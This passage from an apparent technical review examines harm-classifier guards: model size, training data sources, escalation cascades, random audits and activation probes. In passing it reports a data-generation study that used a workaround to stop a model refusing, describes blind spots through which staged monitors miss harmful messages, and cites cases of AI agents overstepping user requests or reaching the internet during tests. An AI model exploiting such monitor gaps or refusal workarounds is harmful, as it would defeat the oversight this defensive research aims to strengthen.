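| Inaccurate or unhelpful content | 0.802 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| All | 0.827 | 0.894 | 0.898 |

Increasing model size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised F1 by 3 to 11 points in all 17 categories of the first two groups. Increasing it again to 8 billion changed those scores by about 1.5 points at most. A smaller guard can thus do worse in every category even when none of them is rare, and the gains from size can level off early. The smallest model here is already larger than a cheap classifier, so the losses at that size could be bigger.

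The gap between model sizes also depends on training. After training on the initial data alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter guard trailed the 4-billion-parameter one by 16 points. Two more rounds of training with generated hard examples reduced the gap to 7. The gap was also smaller on five sets of prompts from other teams, where the three sizes had average F1 scores of 0.737, 0.759 and 0.745. Some of the larger models' lead on the main test may therefore come from learning the style of the pipeline that produced both the training and test data.

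On the same test, increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters left its F1 for inaccurate content at about 0.45. *CHILLGuard*'s smallest model, which was trained on examples of such content, averaged 0.80 on the group that includes it.

Size makes little difference in ShieldGemma, Google's family of guard models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports that the two larger models beat the smallest by less than 2% on average across harm types. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a paper on IBM's guards, tested all three on a pool of outside datasets. From smallest to largest, their AUPRC was 0.704, 0.707 and 0.718, and their recall was 28%, 26% and 30%, with a precision of 85% or more. The largest model has more than 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but ranked harmful text hardly any better, and all three missed most of it at the threshold used.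 A lower threshold would have helped each model more than extra parameters did. The low recall may also be partly due to the test's setup, which gave ShieldGemma only its policy on dangerous content.

Smaller guard models occasionally score higher than larger ones, but not always because they classify better. On rules from the EU's data protection law, Kang and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.526 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 0.461 for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model scored between 0.455 and 0.590 in all 27 categories, which is about what random guessing would score on such balanced data. Zaratiana and colleagues provide stronger evidence for small models. Their 0.3-billion-parameter encoder came within 1.7 points of the best average F1 on prompts, in a comparison that included guards many times larger, though that average doesn't show how the encoder did on any one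 kind of harm.

Errors in test labels can hide a larger model's real advantage. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of $a(1-e)+(1-a)e$, and the gap between two models is multiplied by $1-2e$. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8 points.

*GuardReasoner* (2025), which describes guards that reason before giving a verdict, shows a larger effect. After its team corrected labels in several prompt benchmarks, average F1 rose from 77.7 to 83.8 for the 1-billion-parameter guard and from 81.1 to 89.9 for the 8-billion-parameter one, widening the gap between them from 3.4 points to 6.1. Llama Guard 3 8B gained only 0.9 points from the same corrections, which may reflect the team's own judgment.

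Label errors are likely to be most common in vague categories such as harmful advice. Bad labels would also produce equal scores for large and small models, so the equal scores on harmful advice are weaker evidence against the compression explanation than they appear.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To settle the question, researchers could train one model family at about five sizes, from 60 million to 8 billion parameters, on the same human-labeled data. For several categories, they would vary the number of training examples from 100 to 10,000 and repeat each run with several random seeds. Some categories should be clearly defined, such as threats against a named person, and others disputed, such as harmful advice. They would train on each category at every number of examples, so that rarity and vagueness vary independently.

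The test would need up to about 300 cases per category to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, because with 100 cases the team could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 points or more. It would also need about 100,000 harmless messages to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with reasonable accuracy. The team could then report each model's AUPRC for each category, and its recall when all models are set to the same false-positive rate. The four explanations predict different results on these measures.

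| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too few examples | Every size does badly with 100 examples and improves as the number grows |
| Compression | Small models trail at the same false-positive rate, and the gap widens as examples become scarcer |
| Badly drawn category | Every size does badly however many examples it has, and human annotators disagree too |
| Threshold | Gaps at a threshold of 0.5 disappear at the same false-positive rate, and AUPRC is similar |

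Training a second set of small models on the largest model's labels would distinguish errors caused by a small model's size from errors it learned from its teacher's labels.

An easier first step would be to run the two Qwen3Guard models on a few hundred new self-harm prompts and a large sample of harmless ones, using the probability of an "unsafe" verdict as the score. If the 11-point gap remained at equal false-positive rates, compression would be the most likely cause. If the gap disappeared, an operator could keep the small model and lower its threshold.

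## Whether more data repairs a rare category

If a classifier misses a rare harm because it had too few examples, more examples should help. Developers can search for them in real traffic, generate them with a language model, or take them from public datasets. Real messages resemble what the classifier will judge, but examples of a rare harm are expensive to find. Generated text is cheap and available for almost any category, but it may not read like what users write. Public datasets are free and often have human labels, but the labels follow other taxonomies and many of the texts are short social media posts.

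In the most direct comparison, labeled real traffic helped most of the rare categories far more than the other data sources did. Few later studies measure how new examples affect a truly rare category.

### Searching real traffic

In active learning, the current classifier helps choose which messages people label next. Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labeled examples from public data and repeated these steps three times:

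1. Train a model on all the labeled data.
2. Use it to score 500,000 messages from OpenAI's traffic.
3. Select about 2,000 of them. Some come from a random draw, some from messages that score above a threshold in a category, and some from messages whose scores are closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
4. Have annotators label the selected messages, and add them to the training data.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with random selection alone. The table shows how many messages annotators would have to label to find 100 cases at the resulting shares, such as 0.03% and 0.67% for hateful threats.

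| Category | Random selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 333,000 | 15,000 |
| Self-harm | 111,000 | 5,400 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 42,000 | 4,100 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 390 |

With active learning, AUPRC on production traffic also rose more in every category than it did with random selection.

Three rounds still produced only about 40 hateful threats. At the rate in the random sample, each batch of 500,000 messages contained about 150, and annotators saw about 13 of them. Eight categories shared the 2,000 places for annotation, so some of the unseen threats may have scored high but not been chosen. The rest probably scored too low.

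The method can easily miss threats among those low-scoring messages. If a threat in unfamiliar wording scores 0.02, only the random draw can select it. Even if that draw supplied half of the 2,000 messages, it would include a hateful threat only about once every three rounds. Active learning therefore mostly adds cases to which the model already gives intermediate scores.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured this blind spot by leaving known groups out of the starting data. They trained a small encoder to find hate speech against religious groups in a public collection of social media comments, where it made up 1.34% of the comments. The starting set contained 50 hateful comments, all against Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each selection method then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds. The table shows results on held-out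 comments from the same collection, averaged over 25 runs.

| Selection method | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other religions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Scores closest to 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Least like the labeled comments | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

Selecting comments with uncertain scores gave worse results than random selection, even though it added 69 hateful comments to the training data and random selection would probably add about a dozen. Most of the 69 targeted Muslims, although nearly two thirds of the hateful comments in the pool targeted other religions.

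Discriminative active learning, the most successful method for the omitted groups, selects comments without using the harm score. It trains a second network to distinguish labeled comments from unlabeled ones, then selects the comments that look least like the labeled set. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 targeted the omitted religions.

Part of the difference in recall comes from how readily each classifier flags a comment. The published averages imply, very roughly, that the classifier trained by the discriminative method wrongly flagged 7% of other comments, and the one trained on uncertain scores 1%. If both had wrongly flagged 1%, the discriminative method's recall on the omitted religions would be about 23% by the bell-curve formula from the previous section, still far above the other classifier's 2%.

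Even when the starting set covered all the religions, selecting comments with uncertain scores produced a classifier that caught only 5% of the hateful comments. The biased starting set therefore doesn't fully explain the low recall. Precision stayed below 0.2 with every method, so none of these classifiers would be much use for automatic blocking.

Active learning nearly eliminated the blind spot on news articles. Silcock and Löwe started with examples of world news and measured recall on sports news, which belonged to the same target class. All eight active-learning methods reached 86% to 91% recall, compared with 56% for random selection. The researchers suggest that a few labeled sports articles were enough for the classifier to learn the rest. Active learning may work similarly well for a harm category with distinctive vocabulary, but results for a loosely defined one may be closer to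 those for religious hate.

Markov and colleagues' selection should be less prone to this problem than selecting by uncertain scores alone, because it also includes random and high-scoring messages. They avoided methods that look for variety because of the computation required, but such methods can be practical on large collections. *A Cost-Effective LLM-based Approach to Identify Wildlife Trafficking in Online Marketplaces* (2025) divides unlabeled advertisements into clusters and uses an algorithm that learns which clusters are worth searching.

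*Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, took nearly the opposite approach to two weak classes. Its team labeled the 900 comments that their model most confidently assigned to those classes. The model improved, especially on one of the two, but the labeled comments were also the cases it was most likely to recognize already.

### Real, generated and public data compared

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues trained models on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 generated examples, then 60,000 labeled messages from production traffic. They also trained on the public examples together with 100,000 unlabeled production messages. The table gives AUPRC on production traffic, averaged over three training runs.

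| Category | Public | Public and generated | Public, generated and labeled production | Public and unlabeled production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.730 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.491 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 | 0.369 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.281 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 | 0.759 |
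| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.643 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.453 |

For self-harm, the generated examples raised AUPRC by 0.023, while the labeled production messages raised it by 0.535. Production messages gave the larger gain in every category except sexual content involving minors.

The team built those 69,000 examples mainly to correct bias about identity groups, so this isn't a fair test of generated data for self-harm or graphic violence. An earlier model had classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team therefore wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a demographic group or an object, so that the model would learn to flag neither the group name nor the insult alone. AUPRC for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, as one would expect from such examples, but they contained little that would help the model detect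 self-harm.

The drop in graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093 may be noise, because the small validation set probably contained only about 14 examples of that category. It probably contained even fewer examples of self-harm, so the exact size of the rise there, from 0.086 to 0.621, is uncertain, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

The experiment also doesn't show how many self-harm examples produced that rise. The 60,000 production messages would include about 54 if they were a random sample, or about 1,100 if the team had found them all by active learning. Fifty-four would be remarkably few to produce that rise, while 1,100 would be close to the number that Cruz Filho and colleagues had for self-harm.

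Results with the unlabeled messages suggest that public data failed partly because it looked unlike real prompts. Markov and colleagues used domain adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict from the classifier's internal representation whether a text is public or from production. The classifier is trained to make that prediction difficult, so it relies less on features such as length and format. On graphic violence, this method scored 0.453 without any labeled production messages, slightly higher than ordinary training with all 219,000 labeled examples. On self-harm, the score rose from 0.063 to 0.281.

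Once the model was trained on labeled production data, the method added little. The self-harm score rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the hate score fell from 0.843 to 0.818. A developer with little labeled traffic would benefit most from the method.

A model can also learn accidental associations from borrowed data. Markov and colleagues found 21 training examples containing the phrase "all immigrants", most of them from a public test suite for hate speech. Annotators had labeled 17 of them harmful, and the model may have learned to treat the phrase itself as harmful. The team concluded that public data is useful for a first version but can lower performance once a developer has enough well-labeled traffic.

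### Generating harmful text

Markov and colleagues also had GPT-3, an early large language model, write their first examples of self-harm and graphic violence, because public datasets had almost none. Their prompts varied the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and the writing level. One self-harm prompt also banned the phrase "self-harm", so that GPT-3 had to describe it in other words.

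For subcategories that were still scarce after several rounds of active learning, they gave the generator real examples and sent its output to annotators. They report a "nontrivial" improvement but no figures.

Adding bulk-generated text without checking its labels hurt performance. The team generated twice as many examples as their labeled training set contained, labeled each one according to what the prompt had asked for, and trained on the two sets together. They suspect that wrong labels do more damage when a developer already has a large, clean dataset, and that earlier studies found benefits because they started with only a handful of labels.

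In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a few known harmful instructions and had it write 100,000 new ones, using a technique that stopped it from refusing. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each instruction, and Llama Guard 3 8B labeled the results. Lee and colleagues then trained a smaller student model, with 435 million parameters, on these examples and an existing labeled dataset.

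The table shows average scores on four public benchmarks for the student, its teacher, and a second student whose extra data came from simple word edits, such as swapping in synonyms.

| Model | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Student, no added data | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student, word edits | 0.713 | 0.816 |
| Student, *HarmAug* | 0.736 | 0.836 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.708 | 0.772 |

*HarmAug* raised average AUPRC by 0.040, but word edits alone raised it by half as much. The rise in F1 was about as large as the variation between training runs. The student therefore ranked harmful text better, but its classifications at the threshold used didn't fully reflect that improvement. AUPRC rose by 0.092 on OpenAI's moderation data and by 0.072 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, but barely changed on HarmBench and fell slightly on the fourth benchmark.

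*HarmAug* doesn't show whether generated data repairs a rare category, because its labels are only "harmful" and "harmless" and its results aren't divided by type of harm. The generated instructions were more varied than the original data. Adding them increased the number of automatically identified groups of similar prompts from 65 to 332, but the new groups may not include rare harms. The student model can also still miss harms that its teacher misses.

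Lee and colleagues also saw diminishing returns as they increased the number of generated examples from 20,000 to 100,000. They suspect the examples repeat one another, because the generator writes each instruction without seeing the previous ones.

Paraphrasing existing prompts adds even less variety, because it can teach a classifier new wording for known requests but can't add missing kinds of request. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) had a language model reword prompts while preserving their meaning, for example by changing the tense. This augmentation alone had a limited effect on the ToxicChat performance of a guard with 300 million parameters.

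### Studies that report results by category

Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025), in *GRAID*, come closest to testing generated data on named categories of harm. They took 600 examples per class from two public datasets, BeaverTails and the WildGuard dataset, and trained two encoders on each. They then generated another 1,800 examples per class in two stages. A language model checked that the second-stage text kept the original label and differed enough from the original wording. The table shows F1 on each dataset's own test set before and after adding the generated examples.

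| Dataset and encoder | Controversial topics | Illegal activities | Insults and toxicity | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.52 → 0.60 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.79 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
| WildGuard, ModernBERT | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| WildGuard, RoBERTa | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.39 → 0.81 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 0.68 |

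Fifteen of the 16 scores rose. Average recall increased by 3 to 8 points and average precision by 6 to 11, so the classifiers didn't improve merely by flagging more text. Rad and colleagues report recall and precision only as averages over classes and give no false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

The largest gain, from 0.39 to 0.81 on illegal activities, started from an oddly low score. The other encoder scored 0.56 on the same data, so part of the gain may be recovery from a poor training run. The experiment also had no version trained on 2,400 real examples per class, so it can't show how generated text compares with real text. None of the four broad classes was rare, since each started with 600 examples and received the same number of new ones.

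Rad and colleagues also tested text that hadn't passed their checks. Average F1 was 1 to 5 points lower than with checked text but higher than with no added text. This fits Markov and colleagues' explanation of their own failure. Unchecked text can help a classifier that starts with 600 examples per class and hurt one that has a large, carefully labeled dataset.

*HaloGuard 1.0* went further in targeting scarce harms by setting a quota of generated examples for each of its 2,940 subcategories and repeating examples from those that fell short. It also generated harmless prompts on the same topic as each harmful subcategory, such as questions about fire investigation to match requests about arson. The 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged 90.5% recall and a 4.3% false-positive rate across benchmarks, but these averages don't show whether the subcategories that received extra examples improved.

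The multilingual results suggest that a shortage of harmful examples does not explain every weakness. The small HaloGuard wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its developers attribute the gap to a shortage of harmful training data. Yet by their figures, harmful examples made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the training data for the two weaker groups, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The cause could instead be poor translations or too little ordinary harmless text.

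A guard's recall can depend heavily on its harmless training examples. In one experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the only harmless examples were 450 safe requests that contained a harm-related word, each in three versions. The resulting guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chatbot prompts a score near 1. Its calibrated threshold rose to 0.9995, and recall fell to 40%, or 18% on external data. Adding ordinary harmless prompts fixed the problem. Increasing the safe requests with harm-related words from 450 to 1,500 brought no further benefit.

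Rare disease diagnosis is a closer parallel to a harm category with almost no real examples. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes a model trained on both real and generated case reports. Real reports covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and generated ones raised coverage to 32.8%. Diagnostic accuracy improved most for the rarest diseases, by 7.3%. But returns diminished quickly, and 30 times as many generated cases per disease would multiply performance by only about 1.3, according to the fitted trend.

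*Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) found that adding generated images improved the average recognition of genetic diseases from faces but made some diseases harder to recognize. In one setup, the amount of generated data that gave the best overall accuracy didn't give the best average over diseases. A guard developer who tunes the amount of generated text on an overall score could likewise miss the amount that gives the best average over harm categories.

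### Data for the gravest harms

The law limits what data developers can collect for some categories. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the United States and many other countries, and US law has no general exception for research. Rules on written material vary more, so developers of text guards usually have more freedom than developers of image classifiers.

Classifiers can detect a category well even when data is scarce, at least for text. After Markov and colleagues added production data, sexual content involving minors had the second-highest AUPRC of their eight categories. But OpenAI could use its own traffic. The team didn't release the test set containing production messages, for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment that most strongly supports using real data.

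A platform's own records can supply some of the missing examples. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, built Sentinel to detect early signs of grooming in chat. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources Sentinel AI to detect harmful chat messages*, the company trained it on past violations of its child-endangerment policy and uses it to scan more than six billion messages a day. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) reports that Sentinel uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar texts close together and different ones far apart. This method suits categories with few examples.

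Roblox (2025) credits Sentinel with helping it submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025. At six billion messages a day, that is about one report per 900 million messages. The count doesn't measure recall or the false-positive rate.

Smaller companies without such records can use a specialist's classifier. Thorn, a child-safety organization, offers a tool that labels messages for grooming and gives each a confidence score. A company can use it to screen for grooming without collecting its own training examples, but it still needs a way to test the tool on its own users' messages.

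Generating the missing text is harder for the most severe categories because language models are trained to refuse such requests. Rad and colleagues found that safety-trained models such as Llama 3 were less effective at writing malicious examples, so they used an older model. Lee and colleagues got usable instructions from their generator only 13% of the time without their workaround. HaloGuard's developers lost 5% to 20% of their harmful examples in most languages because the models refused to translate them. One refusal in Swahili passed their filter and entered the data as an ordinary example. If models refuse the most severe requests most often, generated datasets will have the fewest examples in the categories where developers most need them.

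Generated training examples could also be misused. A prompt asking for help with a biological weapon contains little dangerous information, but a realistic answer might contain a great deal. Safe training data is therefore harder to produce for a guard that screens answers than for one that screens prompts.

### A fair test of added data

Researchers could start with a classifier trained on 100 examples of a rare, severe category, such as instructions for self-harm. They would train several new versions, each with 1,000 more examples from a different source: active learning, a search for varied cases, generated text that people have checked, or public datasets. Another version would get a lower threshold and no new examples. That comparison is essential because class weights greatly improved self-harm F1 without new data in tests by Cruz Filho and colleagues.

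As in the proposed test of model size, the researchers would need about 300 test cases and compare recall at the same false-positive rate. They should find those cases without using any of the methods being compared, and score explicit and indirect cases separately to check for blind spots.

If the version with the lower threshold did as well as the others, the category didn't need more data. If real examples helped and generated ones didn't, the generated text probably didn't resemble what users write. If no source helped, the cause is more likely a vague definition or a network too small to learn the distinction.

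The researchers should also compare active learning with generated text at equal cost. At the rates Markov and colleagues found, collecting 1,000 hateful threats by active learning would mean labeling about 150,000 messages. Annotators could check 1,000 generated threats in about a day, so generated text could be a better use of the budget even if each example improved the classifier much less.

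## Whether a larger model can catch what the small one misses

In escalation, a cheap classifier reads every message and passes the suspicious ones to a larger model, which makes the final decision. This keeps costs low because the larger model reads only a small part of the traffic, but it also means the larger model can't catch harmful messages that the cheap classifier doesn't pass on.

### What escalation costs and what it can catch

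Let $R_1$ be the share of a category's harmful messages that the cheap classifier passes on, and $R_2$ the larger model's recall on those messages. The system's recall is

$$R=R_1R_2.$$

If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per message, the larger model costs $c_2$, and the operator escalates a share $e$ of all traffic, the average cost per message is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2.$$

Suppose the larger model costs 50 times as much per prompt as the cheap classifier and runs on 5% of traffic. Using both then costs 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5 times as much as the cheap classifier alone, and 7% as much as running the larger model on everything. Suppose also that 400 of a million prompts are about self-harm and the cheap classifier sends half of them to the larger model. If the larger model has 95% recall, it catches 190 of the 200 it receives, so the system's recall is 47.5%. Even a perfect larger model would raise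 that only to 50%, because the other 200 prompts never reach it.

Escalating more traffic to the larger model helps, but how much depends on how well the small classifier ranks harmful examples in the category above harmless traffic. The table applies the earlier bell-curve model of scores to two invented categories. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier has 80% recall on the easy category and 25% on the hard one.

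| Traffic escalated | Cost (cheap classifier alone = 1) | Harm passed on, easy category | Harm passed on, hard category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 53% | 7% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 80% | 25% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 94% | 50% |
| 20% | 11 | 99% | 79% |
| 50% | 26 | 99.9% | 95% |

The operator has to escalate half of all traffic for 95% of the hard category to reach the larger model. The system then costs about half as much as using the larger model for everything.

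Escalation helps precision more than recall. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, gives an example where 5% of items are true findings. A first stage with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate has a precision of 0.14. Adding a second stage with 85% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises precision to 0.57. Out of 1,000 items, a person reviews about 67 instead of 330, but the system misses 12 of the 50 true findings instead of 5. The gain in precision disappears if both stages make the same mistakes. This is a real risk when the small classifier was trained on the larger model's labels, because both may wrongly flag the same harmless text.

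Few published figures cover both stages of a working system. mbgsec (2026), a security blog, quotes figures from Anthropic for a filter that checks an AI agent's actions. A fast stage reviews every action, and a slower one reviews those that the fast stage flags.

| | Fast stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
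| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but also dismissed some correct flags. On the real cases, $R_1$ is 93.4% and $R_2$ about 89%, so the slower stage missed more of them than the fast one did. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the final miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. Agent actions also differ from harmful messages, but these results show that a careful second stage can lower recall as well as false alarms.

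### Confident misses

Some systems escalate only the messages that the small classifier scores near its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.15, for example, the larger model reads everything that scores between 0.35 and 0.65. If 60 of 100 self-harm messages score above that band, 15 fall inside it and 25 score below, the system's recall can't exceed 75%, because the larger model never reads the 25 lowest-scoring messages. Cruz Filho and colleagues found that most misses are classified as "safe", which makes this a serious concern, although their finding doesn't show how many of those misses had very low scores.

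*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a guard that passes borderline messages to a final stage. Widening the margin that counts as borderline from 0.05 to 0.15 changed F1 by no more than a few thousandths on hate speech and personal data. If most errors had been borderline, the wider margin should have corrected more of them. Either the remaining errors were confident enough to fall outside the wider margin, or the final stage was no better at judging the extra messages.

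The guard's threshold for toxic text was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 covered every score from 0 to 0.30. Most samples then went to the final stage, and the average delay rose from 59 to 75 milliseconds. The paper recommends a margin of 0.05 for this category, which reduces the delay but means that samples scoring below 0.10 never reach the final stage. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) uses a similar rule inside a single classifier, which computes the terms that need more computation only while the score lies between two limits.

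*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) argues that escalation of this kind depends entirely on calibration. A badly calibrated small model keeps hard cases it can't handle, and accuracy falls with no visible sign. But good calibration is not enough for a rare category. Suppose a million prompts include 400 self-harm prompts, and the small model gives 900,000 of the million an average self-harm score of 0.0001. If that average is exactly right, those 900,000 still contain 90 of the 400. If the true rate were 0.0002, they would contain 180, but the calibration error would be only one hundredth of a percentage point, too small to notice in most tests.

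For rare and severe harms, an operator should escalate every message that the small model scores above a low threshold. A message with a 2% chance of being about self-harm is 50 times as likely to be about self-harm as the average message, even though the small model is fairly certain that it isn't.

### Passing on more of a rare category

The simplest remedy is a lower escalation threshold for that category alone. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains why operators can tolerate the extra flags. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so users don't notice most false alarms. In the example above, raising the escalated share from 1% to 5% for one category increases compute from 1.5 to 3.5. The easy category gains 14 points and the hard one gains 25, but half of the hard category still never reaches the larger model.

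The small classifier can filter by topic, which is easier than judging danger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a system whose first tier is a fast model that determines only whether content is related to biology. A larger model then judges whether the content is dangerous. Biology is a common subject, so a developer can train the filter on ordinary text without needing thousands of requests about biological weapons. If biology made up 3% of traffic, and the filter caught 98% of it and wrongly passed on another 1% of messages, the cost would be about 3 in the table's units. The larger model would receive nearly all the requests about biological weapons, if those requests are as easy to recognize as other biology.

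Using a broad filter to choose what a larger model reviews works less well for harms that aren't tied to a particular topic. Harassment can be about anything, and a message about giving away belongings, which can be a sign of suicide risk, may not mention death or distress. A filter broad enough to catch that message might send a large share of all personal conversations to the larger model.

Anthropic's *alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes a search for cases in which the company's models had reached the real internet during tests. A broad filter looked for signs of internet access, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the filter passed on. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. Checking a filter against known cases is sensible and easy, but finding four out of four is consistent with a true recall as low as about 51%.

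Another remedy is to let either of two classifiers block content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports recall for one classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the images. The test used prompts written to produce forbidden images, and the figures cover only images that a separate grader judged to break the rules.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
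| Forbidden images in the test | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Caught by both | 68.5% | 37.3% |

The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows how the same two checks would have performed if the system had blocked an image only when both agreed, as in escalation. In standard mode, recall would have been 68.5% instead of 96.1%. The two checks examine different things and missed mostly different images, so requiring both to agree lets through the images that only one of them caught.

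Both checks have to run on everything, though, and their false alarms add up. OpenAI doesn't report a false-positive rate or what either check costs to run, and it combines all kinds of harm in its results. So the result supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that the arrangement is affordable for text or helps with a rare category.

### Random audits of unflagged traffic

Even with lower thresholds and topic filters, some messages never reach the larger model. An operator can estimate how much harm those messages contain by sending a random sample of them to the larger model.

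A hypothetical service receives 100 million prompts a day, of which 40,000 are about self-harm. Its small classifier escalates 5% of all prompts, including half of the self-harm ones, which leaves 20,000 self-harm prompts among the 95 million it doesn't escalate. Each day, a larger model rereads a random 1% of the unescalated prompts, or 950,000. About 200 of these are about self-harm, and with 95% recall the larger model finds 190. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, people have about 1,140 prompts to check, which takes nine and a half hours at 30 seconds each.

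Scaling up the 190 confirmed cases gives an estimate of 19,000 missed prompts, with a sampling error of about 14% either way. The audit raises the cost from 3.5 to about 4 in the units used above. It is much faster than having people read random traffic, and the confirmed cases can become training examples that the small classifier didn't help select. But the audit directly catches only about 1% of the missed prompts, and it catches them too late to block an answer.

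An auditing model also can't find harm that it doesn't recognize. People need to read some messages that neither classifier flagged, or look for cases in other sources. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a threat-intelligence team that searches for misuse its detection systems may miss. The team compares signs such as spikes in account activity with normal use and checks them against outside reports.

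The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the closest published example of an audit, in which a large model reread about 133 million exchanges with contractors that had run without the usual first-stage classifiers. The model flagged 1,197 exchanges, or one in 111,000, and staff read the 62 that remained unexplained. Rereading every exchange avoided sampling error. But contractors' work isn't typical traffic, and the audit couldn't show what the classifiers would have missed, because they were off.

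### Classifiers that read a model's activations

When a language model processes a message, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

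A probe is a very small classifier, but it can use distinctions that a large model has learned. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested how far this compensates for the probe's small size. They trained several classifiers on about 70,000 generated prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They compared the classifiers' recall at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

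The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer matched a classifier that uses 25% as much. One probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier because it averaged activations over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long text could have little effect on the result. Another probe avoided this problem by scoring each token and using the highest running average.

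Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used these methods to screen prompts for the largest classifier. The best combinations needed less than a tenth of the computation that the largest classifier used alone, with little loss in performance. At some settings, the combination did slightly better than the largest classifier alone, probably because the two made different errors and the screening removed more false alarms than correct detections. Prompts that scored below the first threshold were treated as harmless, so harmful prompts that the screening confidently scored as harmless were still missed. The researchers suggest sorting prompts into harmless, harmful and unsure instead, which would save more computation on high-scoring prompts but still miss harmful prompts with low scores.

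*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar savings at Google DeepMind, where probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and passes the other cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it passed on 8% of cases, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

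Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the most detailed compute figures for staged systems in use. Their classifiers look for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a rare and severe category. In one system, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Relative to running the second stage on all traffic, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A larger second-stage model would therefore have added relatively little to the total compute.

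Their later system replaced the first stage with a probe, which sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system averaged the two scores. The next table compares four systems. In it, a serious failure is an attack that got a hired tester detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious failures | Test queries | Live queries refused |
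|---|---|---|---|---|
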